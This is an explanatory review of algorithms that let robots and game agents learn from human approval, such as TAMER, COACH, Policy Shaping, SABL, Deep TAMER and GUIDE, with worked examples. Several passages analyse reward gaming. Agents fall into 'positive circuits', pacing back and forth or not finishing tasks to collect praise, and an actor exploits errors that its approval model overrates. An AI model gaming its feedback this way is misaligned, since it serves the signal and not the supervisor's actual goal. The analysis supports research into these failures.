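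The robot in the trials, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera, decided 30 times a second whether to move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. Its trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. Each button had its own λ, the factor by which an action's credit shrank with each later decision. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action from one second earlier got about a fifth as much credit as the latest one. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier got more than 80% as much. The trainer could therefore use +1 and −1 to judge the most recent actions, and +4 to reward a long sequence of them.

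Long eligibility traces make COACH behave more like an agent that adds up reward. If a supervisor praises more than they criticise, the excess praise cancels out when each signal affects only one action. But a long trace also credits earlier actions with the praise that follows them, so actions that prolong the task look better than they are.

### The robot that unlearned

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. It learned to follow a pink ball, to approach the ball from afar but back away when near, and to hide from it. The trainer built up the other two behaviours from parts. To teach the robot to travel between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object and turn away, then put both in the room. To teach it to go to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder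 and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

With TAMER, the same robot learned the first three behaviours but failed at the other two. It also tended to forget what it had already learned as it learned new behaviours. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to how TAMER fits its predictions to the size of each signal, and constructed a case in which praise made the robot abandon the praised action.

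They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first praised it for staying near the ball with many quick presses of the praise button, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they pressed the button once to praise it, it drove forward.

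Suppose, for example, that the model predicts an approval of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A single press for staying gives it a label of +1. If the update moves the prediction halfway to that label, it falls to 2.5, and moving forward now has the higher predicted approval. COACH can't fail this way because a positive signal for staying always makes staying more probable.

Supervisors praise less as an agent improves, so this could easily happen outside a constructed case. The trials are weaker evidence that COACH is the better algorithm overall. The only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who used teaching strategies it was designed for, and the results are descriptions without scores.

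A simulation gives a broader comparison. The agent had to cross a grid of 40 cells to a goal while avoiding a row of forbidden cells, and a program supplied one of three kinds of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward (+5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells) | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
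| Approval of correct actions (+1 each, plus the rewards above) | Avoided finishing | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Advantage over current behaviour | 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled other kinds of feedback best. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAMER, because the version tested added each signal to a running total, whereas the original corrects a prediction towards the signal. Under advantage feedback, old praise for a mediocre action would stay in the total until enough criticism outweighed it, but would fade sooner from the original's prediction.

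### Counting approvals as evidence

A third approach ignores the size of the signal and asks how likely it is that the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the supervisor knows the best action in each state but that the agent sometimes receives the wrong label, because of a slip of the finger, for example. Her consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals an action has received in a state, the probability that it is the right one is

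C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The formula is easier to follow as odds, which are even before any feedback, when Δ = 0. A correct label is four times as likely as a wrong one, so each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4. Two approvals make the odds 16 to 1. If C = 0.5, the labels are right only half the time, so feedback doesn't change the probability.

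If only one action in each state can be correct, evidence against one action is also evidence for the others. Suppose the corridor robot has received two net approvals for going right and one disapproval for going left. The disapproval multiplies the odds that going right is correct by another factor of 4, which brings them to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward, using a version of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the agent's own experience gives going right a probability of 0.3, and the supervisor's two approvals give it 0.94, the combined probability is

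(0.3 × 0.94) ÷ (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06) ≈ 0.87

This removes the need to choose how many points a "right" is worth, which was a problem for earlier methods. It also removes the need for a schedule that reduces the supervisor's influence over time, because the agent's own probabilities become more decisive as it gains experience.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program giving the feedback. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant no improvement over an agent without feedback. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Knox and Stone's best method, which adds approval to the agent's Q-values when it chooses an action, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the program labelled only half the actions and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against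 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

Advise's advantage was clearer in a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states. The other methods had been tuned on the small game, and with those settings the supervisor's influence faded so soon that her feedback made almost no difference. Advise needed no retuning, but it does need an estimate of C. If that estimate is far too low, the agent almost ignores the supervisor. An estimate that is too high did no harm in these games, but it could make a mistake persist when labels are rare.

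These tests used a program in place of people, and the assumptions fit people less well. Multiplying the odds is valid only if errors are independent. If a supervisor is wrong about a state, the agent becomes more confident in her mistake each time she repeats it. The people who praised any step along the garden path would mislead Advise in this way.

Policy-dependent feedback causes a similar problem. Suppose the supervisor approves of a mediocre action five times while it is still an improvement on the agent's current behaviour. With C = 0.8, Advise then puts the odds that the action is right at 1,024 to 1. If she later raises her standards, she has to disapprove of it five times to bring the odds back to even. COACH's model of feedback accounts for this change in her standards, but Advise treats it as noise.

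### Learning how a supervisor uses silence

Advise learns nothing from an action that gets no label. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat silence as evidence as well. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a supervisor with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋. The probability of silence after an action that really was right is then

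(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

and after a wrong one it is εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋. With ε = 0.05, these come to:

| Supervisor's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises, seldom punishes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Usually does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Punishes, seldom praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Silence from the first supervisor is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so it is almost as informative as punishment. Silence from the second supervisor gives no evidence either way, and silence from the third amounts to praise. SABL looks for the policy that makes all the praise, punishment and silence so far most likely.

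SABL needs the supervisor's habits as an input, but an extension, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some state, the agent can check how often she stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. It estimates μ₊ and μ₋ using its current guess about the policy, uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

Loftin and colleagues tested SABL and I-SABL with people training the rat-chasing dog, which had to learn the correct direction for 12 rat positions. In one study, SABL learned all 12 in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that averaged feedback as numbers and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero. In another study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

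SABL's fall from 53% to 23% shows how much the results depend on the trainers. The first study recruited university students and people from dog-training forums, while the second recruited only from the forums. Dog trainers may rely more on silence, which would explain why inferring their habits helped so much, but Loftin and colleagues didn't test this. Many participants also gave up before finishing one session (55 of 126 in the first study).

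In simulations, wrong assumptions about how a supervisor gives feedback slowed SABL or made it fail. The supervisor was a program that mostly praised and seldom punished, and the task was a grid with 192 candidate policies. I-SABL learned the right policy in about 69 steps. SABL took 65 steps when given the program's actual rates of praise and punishment, and 153 when set to expect frequent praise and frequent punishment. When set to expect a supervisor who mostly punished, SABL failed in most runs because it treated every silence after a mistake as approval.

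Like Advise, SABL assumes that the supervisor's standard stays fixed. Its model cannot represent someone who stops praising a correct action because the agent has mastered it. As her praise becomes less frequent, I-SABL could wrongly infer that she tends to give no feedback on correct actions.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

COACH's advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. A supervisor with a fixed standard might instead compare it with the best available action. This gives the optimal advantage:

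A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q* and V* are values for an agent that acts optimally from then on. The difference Q* − V* is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action, regardless of how the agent has been behaving.

Knox and colleagues argue that people's comparisons of video clips reflect this quantity better than they reflect reward. Suppose each step in the corridor has a reward of −1, and someone compares a clip of two steps towards the goal with a clip of two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so someone who judged by reward alone would call it a tie. But the second clip leaves the robot four steps further from the goal than the first, and most people would judge it worse for that reason. The optimal advantage is 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second.

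A standard algorithm for learning from comparisons assumes that people judge by reward. If they judge by advantage instead, the algorithm learns an estimate of the optimal advantage function, A*, but uses it as a reward function, and the agent sums its values over time.

If the estimate is exact, this does no harm. In the corridor, a step right earns 0 and a step left −2, so pacing back and forth only loses points. The best return from any state is 0, and the value of an action is therefore

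Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0

The discount factor doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, and planning ahead wastes computation, because the action with the highest immediate score is already the best one.

Problems arise when the best action in some state doesn't score exactly 0. This can easily happen, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how clips of equal length compare. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a step right scores 1.5 and a step left scores −0.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still goes right, but one that maximises the sum of its scores with γ = 1 falls into a positive circuit, stepping back and forth because each right-left pair adds 1 to its total.

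Knox and colleagues studied comparisons, but the algebra applies equally to approval. The corridor's original supervisor gives scores of +1 and −0.5, and the best action gets +1. Subtracting the highest score in each state removes the positive circuit, as Clip did. But an agent that plans ahead then chooses exactly the same actions as one that doesn't, so if approval is an advantage, adding it up over time gains nothing.

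### Choosing between the readings

Treating approval as a reward fits people's behaviour worst. People kept praising learners that exploited the praise, even when a simple change would have stopped the exploitation. The evidence is less clear on whether approval is a comparison with current behaviour, as COACH assumes, or evidence about the right action, as Policy Shaping and SABL assume. The sign of people's feedback shifts with the agent's behaviour, which Policy Shaping and SABL can't represent. But people also keep praising an agent after it stops improving, and their silence can carry meaning. COACH accounts for neither. It suits a supervisor who watches throughout training and raises her standards as the agent improves, while Policy Shaping and SABL make better use of a few signals from someone whose standard doesn't change.

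| Reading | What it assumes about the supervisor | When it fails | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Her signals have a fixed meaning as amounts, and the agent should collect as much as it can | Praise outweighs blame around a loop; for TAMER, which looks only at the next action, when weaker praise lowers a prediction | Q-learning, VI-TAMER, TAMER (γ = 0) |
| Advantage over current behaviour | She knows how the agent usually acts and what its actions lead to | She misjudges its policy, or surplus praise builds up through a long trace | COACH, E-COACH |
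| Evidence about the right action | She has a fixed target policy and makes random, independent errors | Her standards rise, she repeats the same mistake, or she praises actions that are merely acceptable | Policy Shaping (Advise), SABL, I-SABL |

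## How can approval carry over to situations the supervisor never judged?

An approval concerns one action in one state, but in many tasks the agent will never be in exactly that state again. In Mountain Car, for example, the state consists of the car's position and velocity, which can take any value within a range, so a table with an entry for every state-action pair would be infinitely long. Rounding position and velocity into 100 bands each would make the table finite but still impractical. With three actions, it would have 30,000 entries, and a supervisor who judged one every two seconds would need almost 17 hours to fill it.

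Policy Shaping, which counts approvals, has the same problem. Its formula gives an action a 50% probability of being optimal in any state that has no labels of its own, even if the supervisor has just approved the same action with the car a millimetre to the left.

The agent therefore has to predict approval in new states from approval in similar ones. In 2009, Knox and Stone recommended that a TAMER agent's learning algorithm generalise to every state the agent hasn't seen. Later methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

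### Spreading an approval to nearby states

Radial basis features measure similarity by distance. Each feature is a bump centred on some state c. Its value is 1 at the centre and fades towards 0 further away:

f(x) = e^(−(x − c)²)

Imagine the corridor without cells, so that the robot's position x can be any number of metres from the left wall. The agent predicts approval with a weighted sum of features, as in Tetris, but keeps separate weights for each action. For going right it has two bumps, centred at 1 m and 2 m, and both weights start at 0. The robot goes right from 1 m and the supervisor presses "good", so the error is 1. With α = 0.5, the weights become

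w₁ = 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5

w₂ = 0.5 × 1 × 0.37 = 0.18

and the predictions for going right are now:

| Position | First bump | Second bump | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m (judged) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 m (never visited) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 4 m (never visited) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A single key press has raised the prediction at 1.5 m almost as much as at 1 m, without changing it at the far end of the corridor. The width of the bumps sets how far an approval spreads. If there is a pit just past 1.5 m, these bumps are too wide, because approval given at 1 m will send the robot into it. Narrower bumps would keep the predictions at the two places separate, but the supervisor would have to judge many more places.

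In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) used bumps like these for Sarsa's estimates of value. For approval they used nearest neighbours, which averages the labels of similar past situations, much as Nexi's model did. The number of situations averaged is the square root of the number of labels, so with 100 labels the agent uses the nearest 10.

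Distance works well as a measure of similarity when the state is only a few numbers. With ten bumps along each dimension, Mountain Car needs 100 bumps because its state has two numbers, but a robot whose state has six needs a million. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so it would need far more.

### When the agent can't try every action

A TAMER agent predicts the approval each available action would receive and takes the action with the highest prediction. This is easy with three actions, but if the car can apply any force from full reverse to full forward, there are infinitely many predictions to compare.

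*Reinforcement learning combined with human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien and Ertel, 2012) introduced ACTAMER, an actor-critic version of TAMER that handles continuous states and actions. In this kind of method, the critic is the approval model, and the actor is a second function that takes in the state and returns an action directly. One way to train the actor is to shift its action in whichever direction the critic predicts more approval. Zhang and colleagues later used this approach in their own continuous version of Deep TAMER.

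Suppose an action is a push of strength a, from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). The critic predicts an approval of 1 − (a − 0.6)², and the actor currently returns 0.2. The slope of the prediction there is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8, so a harder push should earn more approval. If the actor moves by a quarter of the slope at each step, its push goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55. It approaches 0.6, where predicted approval is highest, without comparing a list of actions.

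Vien and Ertel report that people successfully trained agents in continuous versions of Mountain Car and Cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. Vien and Ertel also combined ACTAMER with the task's own reward, both after the supervisor had finished training and while she was still training. *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien, Ertel and Chung, 2013) describes the same two tasks at greater length. Both tasks have only a few state variables, so the results are evidence that the method can handle continuous actions, but little evidence about whether it would work for robots that see through a camera.

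Continuous actions remained uncommon in this field for years afterwards. Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, combined binary feedback with the task's reward in an algorithm called CAIR. It beat leading reinforcement learning algorithms early in training on two simulated robot tasks, although the feedback came from simple programs rather than people.

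### Learning from images

The state in Warnell and colleagues' bowling game was the two latest screen images, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. Deep TAMER handles this many inputs by doing most of the learning before the supervisor starts giving feedback.

Warnell and colleagues first have an agent play at random to collect images. They use these images to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses each state to 100 numbers and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from them. They then keep the encoder's 76,035 parameters fixed, so the supervisor's signals only have to train a small network of about 2,000 weights that predicts approval from the 100 numbers.

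A feedback replay buffer lets the agent reuse each signal. The buffer stores every signal with the steps that signal may refer to. The agent updates its model as soon as a signal arrives, and every 10 steps it updates again with a random sample of stored signals. People gave a signal about once every 25 steps, or on the order of 1,000 in a session, so the agent learned from old feedback more often than from new.

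Nine people played two games, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and had passed a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine finished better than the person who had trained them. A linear TAMER agent that people trained on the same images learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score also failed in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, algorithms of that kind had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270.

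Bowling is an easy game for this method because the agent needs to recognise few kinds of situation. Only the position of the throw and one change of spin matter, and the lane always looks the same. The trainers mostly waited to see how many pins fell before they pressed a key, two to four seconds after the decision that mattered. When eight people trained agents with a delay model that favoured shorter delays, the agents did worse, so the wide time window explains part of the success.

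*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends COACH, which uses each feedback signal to change the policy directly, in a similar way. Deep COACH also has a fixed, pre-trained encoder and a replay buffer, but the buffer holds windows of up to ten steps, each ending in a signal.

Replay is awkward for COACH, because a signal is about the policy the agent had at the time. Deep COACH multiplies each stored step's contribution by

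probability of the action now ÷ probability of the action then

so an action that has become half as likely counts half as much. In theory this correction needs an agent that picks actions at random according to its probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues had theirs always take the most probable action, since a trainer can't easily judge erratic behaviour. The ratio also leaves the signal itself alone. Praise for a mediocre action that was once an improvement stays in the buffer as praise, although COACH's whole premise is that such praise goes out of date.

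Another addition is a bonus for keeping the action probabilities nearly equal. If going forward has a probability of 36% and each turn has 32%, one or two disapprovals are enough to make the agent do something else. If going forward had a probability of 98%, it would take many disapprovals, and the trainer might give up first. The original COACH, using the same encoder, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever feedback it received.

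The tests used a room in Minecraft, a three-dimensional video game, slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. The agent saw only images, and could move forward or turn left or right. In one task it had to reach a gold block, and both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER did so reliably after a few attempts. In the other it had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this, while Deep TAMER kept stopping. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes for each task. But two of the paper's authors did all the training, in five trials of the first task and three of the second, so it is unclear whether a newcomer could do the same.

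These trials also showed a drawback of generalising with a network. All its predictions share the same weights, so an update about one situation can spoil what the agent has learned about another. Deep COACH sometimes began to cut across the middle of the room late in training, and usually recovered after a few more updates. In some trials, Deep TAMER never recovered.

### Allowing for wrong labels

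Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both take the supervisor's signals at face value. Deep Policy Shaping, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, keeps Policy Shaping's assumption that a label is correct with probability C, and replaces the count of approvals with a network. For each action, the network estimates the probability y that the action is right in the current state. The chance of an approval is then

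yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

and the chance of a disapproval is y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it received as likely as possible.

Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to an action being right, and the supervisor disapproves of it. With C = 0.8, the probability of disapproval was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, high enough that the network changes its estimate only a little. If the network treated every label as correct, that probability would have been 0.1 and the change would have been much larger. Like Advise, the agent multiplies these estimates by its own action probabilities, but it also gradually reduces their influence.

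Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target. The state was continuous, but the arm had only five actions. A trained network played the supervisor and labelled an action every 10 steps for the first 10,000 steps. The researchers compared three agents, averaging over 100 random settings of each algorithm, because nobody can ask a real supervisor to repeat her work while a designer tunes the software:

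| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping against no feedback | DQN-TAMER against no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% better | 5% better, not significant |
| 75% | 4% better, not significant | 1% better, not significant |
| 60% | 2% worse, not significant | 6% worse |

Oddly, a method built for noisy labels showed its only clear advantage when there was no noise. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account, also compares the best of ten settings for each algorithm. In that comparison, Deep Policy Shaping beat DQN-TAMER by 14% with 75% correct labels, but DQN-TAMER was slightly ahead at 60%. The noise did little harm, but Wei and colleagues always gave the algorithm the true value of C, and the simulated errors were independent.

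### A model that takes over from the supervisor

More recent work looks at what happens after the supervisor leaves. In Zhang and colleagues' GUIDE, the supervisor uses a mouse to give scores from −1 to 1, and the agent adds them to the task's own reward at every step. A second network learns to predict her scores from the images and actions. To keep this network from memorising the scores, GUIDE holds out one episode in five and stops training when predictions for the held-out episodes stop improving. The supervisor leaves after 10 minutes, and the network supplies the scores for another 10.

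The 50 participants, who knew nothing about the algorithm, each trained agents in three games. One was a version of bowling, and the other two took place in mazes. In the first maze game, the agent searched for treasure and saw only the parts of the maze it had explored. In the second, it chased an opponent that ran away. In both maze games, the agent earned 10 points for succeeding and lost 1 for every step.

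All the methods did about equally well at bowling. In the mazes, GUIDE agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the task's reward alone, and got to the same level in half the time. Two minutes of feedback were enough to make them explore the treasure maze faster. Averaged over all 50 people, they beat the continuous version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Part of that gap must come from the task's reward, which only GUIDE used.

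The rules of GUIDE's mazes protect against positive circuits, which might otherwise arise because GUIDE treats approval as reward and discounts future reward only slightly (γ = 0.99). The supervisor's score can't exceed 1 and every step carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that wanders about to please the supervisor earns nothing at best. A task without a penalty for each step would be a harder test.

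Before training, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, and the 15 with the highest scores trained better agents. The evidence about the stand-in network is weaker. Zhang and colleagues examined its predictions on episodes it hadn't seen and found them sensible, but the agent was still receiving the task's reward as well, so we can't attribute its progress in the second 10 minutes to the network alone.

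Ji and Chen worked on exactly this stage. They reused the recordings, with the scores turned into comparisons within five-second windows. Their reward model gives each clip a number r and predicts that clip A will beat clip B with probability

e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A's number is 1 and B's is 0, for example, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the comparisons. The agent then learned from the model for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game, with nobody watching.

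This version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, beat GUIDE in all three games when it used recordings from the 15 people who had done best on the tests, but with all 50 people it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure maze. Comparing scores within a short window can't help if the person wasn't paying attention.

Pref-GUIDE Voting therefore combines the judgments of models trained on different people. Each of the 50 models judges every pair of clips, and a new model learns from the average vote. If 35 of the 50 prefer clip A, the label is 0.7. A simple majority vote would turn both 26 votes and 50 votes into a label of 1, and it worked less well in all three games. Training one model on everybody's comparisons at once also worked less well, except in bowling. Pref-GUIDE Voting gave the best results in every game, and in the mazes it even beat an expert-designed reward based on distances and explored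 area. It made little difference whether the agents had started with one of the 15 best trainers or with any of the 50.

The comparison with GUIDE is not quite even, because GUIDE learned from one person at a time, while fifty people giving 10 minutes each provide more than eight hours of feedback per maze game. Voting also relies on the assumption that when people disagree, somebody is mistaken. That is reasonable when everyone wants the agent to find the treasure, but owners of household robots may want different things, and an average of 50 households would then describe none of them well.

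### How the predictions go wrong

A function that spreads approval to similar states also spreads errors. In Ji and Chen's recordings, some nearly identical clips got very different scores. A table would store those scores separately, but a network has to fit both with one compromise score, which then affects its predictions for every similar clip.

Replay can make it harder to handle a supervisor whose standards change during training. TAMER's incremental updates favour recent judgements, but Deep TAMER keeps every signal and samples old and new alike, so lenient early praise counts as much as stricter judgements made later.

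Labels are also scarce. A network with 2,000 weights can fit 1,000 signals in many ways that give the same results for the judged states but different results elsewhere. Pre-training, replay and comparisons all make better use of the signals, but they can't add new judgements. The 45 comparisons derived from ten scores in a five-second window, for example, contain no more information than the scores themselves. An agent could instead choose when to ask for feedback. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025), a simulated arm requested help only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube every time with half as many requests as an arm that asked constantly. This is weak evidence for choosing the moment carefully, because an arm that asked at random moments did just as well with slightly fewer requests,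 and the helper was a program that supplied the right action instead of approving or disapproving.

The most serious failures come from predictions far from any label. Radial basis features are fairly safe there, because every bump fades with distance and the prediction returns to 0. But nearest neighbours uses the closest labels however distant they are, and a network outputs a number for any image. The agent then makes matters worse by choosing the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one familiar action reliably earns 0.3, and five unfamiliar actions all deserve 0 but have predictions of −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. These errors are small and nearly cancel out, but the agent picks the action predicted at 0.5 over the one that earns 0.3. The actor in an actor-critic method searches out such errors even more thoroughly, because its updates move it towards whatever the critic overrates.

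While the supervisor is watching, her disapproval corrects this quickly. Once she leaves, the approval model stops changing, and the agent can learn of its mistake only from the task's reward, if there is one.

One safeguard is to estimate how far to trust a prediction. Deep Policy Shaping uses an ensemble, a set of predictors that share most of their network. Where they disagree, their average tends towards 50%, and the agent relies on its own experience. Knox, Setapen and Stone's agent instead gives the approval model more influence near recently judged states, as in Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments. It keeps a record e, with one entry for each feature of the state. An entry rises towards 1 when she judges a state with that feature and otherwise fades. The model's influence in a state is then

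weight = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

which ranges from 0 to the constant c.

Knox and colleagues tested two ways of using approval in Mountain Car. Two of the researchers trained agents for ten attempts each, starting at the beginning, after 20 attempts or after 60, and the agents then continued alone until attempt 500. When the weighted prediction of approval affected only the choice of action, the agents did better than Sarsa alone at every starting time. When it was added to the task's reward, they improved at first, but their performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer stopped and took about 100 more to recover.

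Knox and colleagues connect the collapse to the way Sarsa passes value from one state to the next, which carries predicted approval into states the trainer never judged. The size of the approval relative to the step penalty probably mattered too. The penalty was 1 per step, but c was 10 for this method, so the approval predicted for a step could far outweigh the penalty, and an agent could get more reward by not finishing. GUIDE also adds predicted approval to the reward after its supervisor has gone, but in its mazes the approval for a step can at most cancel the penalty.

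## What changes when outcomes are random and other people are involved?

In the corridor, a step to the right always brings the robot closer to the goal, so it makes no difference whether the supervisor judges the step or its result. This choice can matter a lot when outcomes depend partly on chance. A robot waiter may take the best route across a crowded room and still drop its tray because a guest stands up at the wrong moment. A supervisor who sees the broken glasses and presses "bad" has mislabeled a good decision. Other people also make the problem harder because they cause many of the accidents and often have their own opinions about what the robot should do.

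### Judging an action by its result

Suppose the waiter can take route A, which succeeds 80% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The supervisor gives +1 if the tray arrives and −1 if it doesn't. The average approval for each route is

A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

The averages rank the routes correctly, but the robot receives only one label at a time. Suppose it starts with a prediction of 0 for both routes, moves a route's prediction halfway towards each new label, and always takes the route with the higher prediction. It tries A first and happens to fail, so its prediction for A falls to −0.5. It then tries B and succeeds, so its prediction for B rises to 0.5. The robot now keeps taking B, the worse route, until it fails twice in a row, which takes about nine more tries on average.

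Smaller updates would make the robot less sensitive to luck but slower to learn. The robot would need about 40 labels for each route for the gap of 0.4 between the two averages to be twice its standard error. A supervisor who knows the odds and judges the choice of route could show the robot which route is better with one signal for each.

The robot can save her most of this work by keeping track of results itself. It learns how much she approves of each result, and averages over the results an action might have:

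Ĥ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Ĥ(s′), summed over every possible next state s′

She then has to label only one delivered tray and one dropped tray, and the robot can count successes on each route while she is away. This works if her approval depends only on the result. If she also dislikes route B because it passes too close to the guests, she still has to judge the route.

Even an exact average of the supervisor's feedback doesn't show how bad the failures are. If the supervisor judges outcomes with only two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval, an action that breaks a glass one time in five averages 0.6, and so does an action that sets fire to the kitchen one time in five. A supervisor who judges by what might happen can disapprove of the fire risk even when no fire starts. Whether this kind of approval also makes agents safer is a separate question.

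Methods that treat approval as evidence have a different problem. Advise, the Policy Shaping algorithm, does not account for luck. Route B would typically collect 12 approvals and 8 disapprovals in 20 tries. With C = 0.8, those four extra approvals give odds of 256 to 1 that B is right. If only one route can be right, the agent will usually favor A because of its better record. If both can be right, the agent becomes almost certain that both are.

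### When the supervisor isn't sure

Luck can confuse the trainer as well as the agent. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) gives the example of poker, where a weak play sometimes wins a lot of money, so a trainer may praise it or not know what to signal. SABL, the algorithm that learns from silence, assumes that trainers praise only the best action, apart from occasional mistakes. The 2020 paper instead assumes that praise becomes gradually less likely as an action gets further from the one the trainer prefers.

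For this, the actions have to lie on a scale, like the brightness levels of a lamp. If a is the agent's action and λ is the supervisor's favourite, the model first calculates how close they are:

k = e^(−(a − λ)² ÷ 2σ²)

The supervisor then praises with probability m₊ × k, punishes with probability m₋ × (1 − 0.99k), and otherwise stays silent. The numbers m₊ and m₋ are roughly her highest rates of praise and punishment, and σ describes how tolerant she is. With m₊ = 0.9, m₋ = 0.7 and σ = 1, the probabilities are:

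| Distance from her favourite | Praise | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The agent knows neither her favourite actions nor her habits, so the algorithm, ABLUF, estimates them in turn. It holds σ fixed and looks for the favourite in each state that best explains all the feedback so far, averaging over the possible values of m₊ and m₋. It then adjusts σ to match how quickly her praise becomes less frequent as actions get further from the favourite. For example, if she praises her favourite 90% of the time and its neighbour 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.56, which gives a σ of about 0.9.

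He and colleagues first tested ABLUF with 40 people who trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of the four edges of the screen and ran to one of six points along it, and the dog had to choose a point without knowing where the rat would go. Each edge had a best point, but the dog could still miss the rat there. The experiment's formulas imply that a best point in the middle of an edge catches the rat about 71% of the time, and the point next to it about 55%. ABLUF needed fewer steps than I-SABL, the version of SABL that infers a supervisor's habits, and caught more rats per step. It also beat UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options, which counted praise as 1, silence as 0 and punishment as −1.

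In the second experiment, 40 students sat in a room with a remote-controlled lamp that had ten brightness levels. The software had to find the level each student liked for reading, watching videos and talking. As a further comparison, students also set the lamp themselves:

| Method | Steps per situation | Total squared distance from the preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 14.7 | 40.5 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 | 23.2 |
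| Student sets the lamp | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| ABLUF | 6.0 | 13.3 |

Surprisingly, judging the lamp took fewer steps than setting it. He and colleagues observed that students who found the light too bright tended to jump to a very dark level and then gradually brighten it. The result shows that people don't know their preferred brightness until they have compared a few levels, but it doesn't show that they would rather train a lamp than turn a dial.

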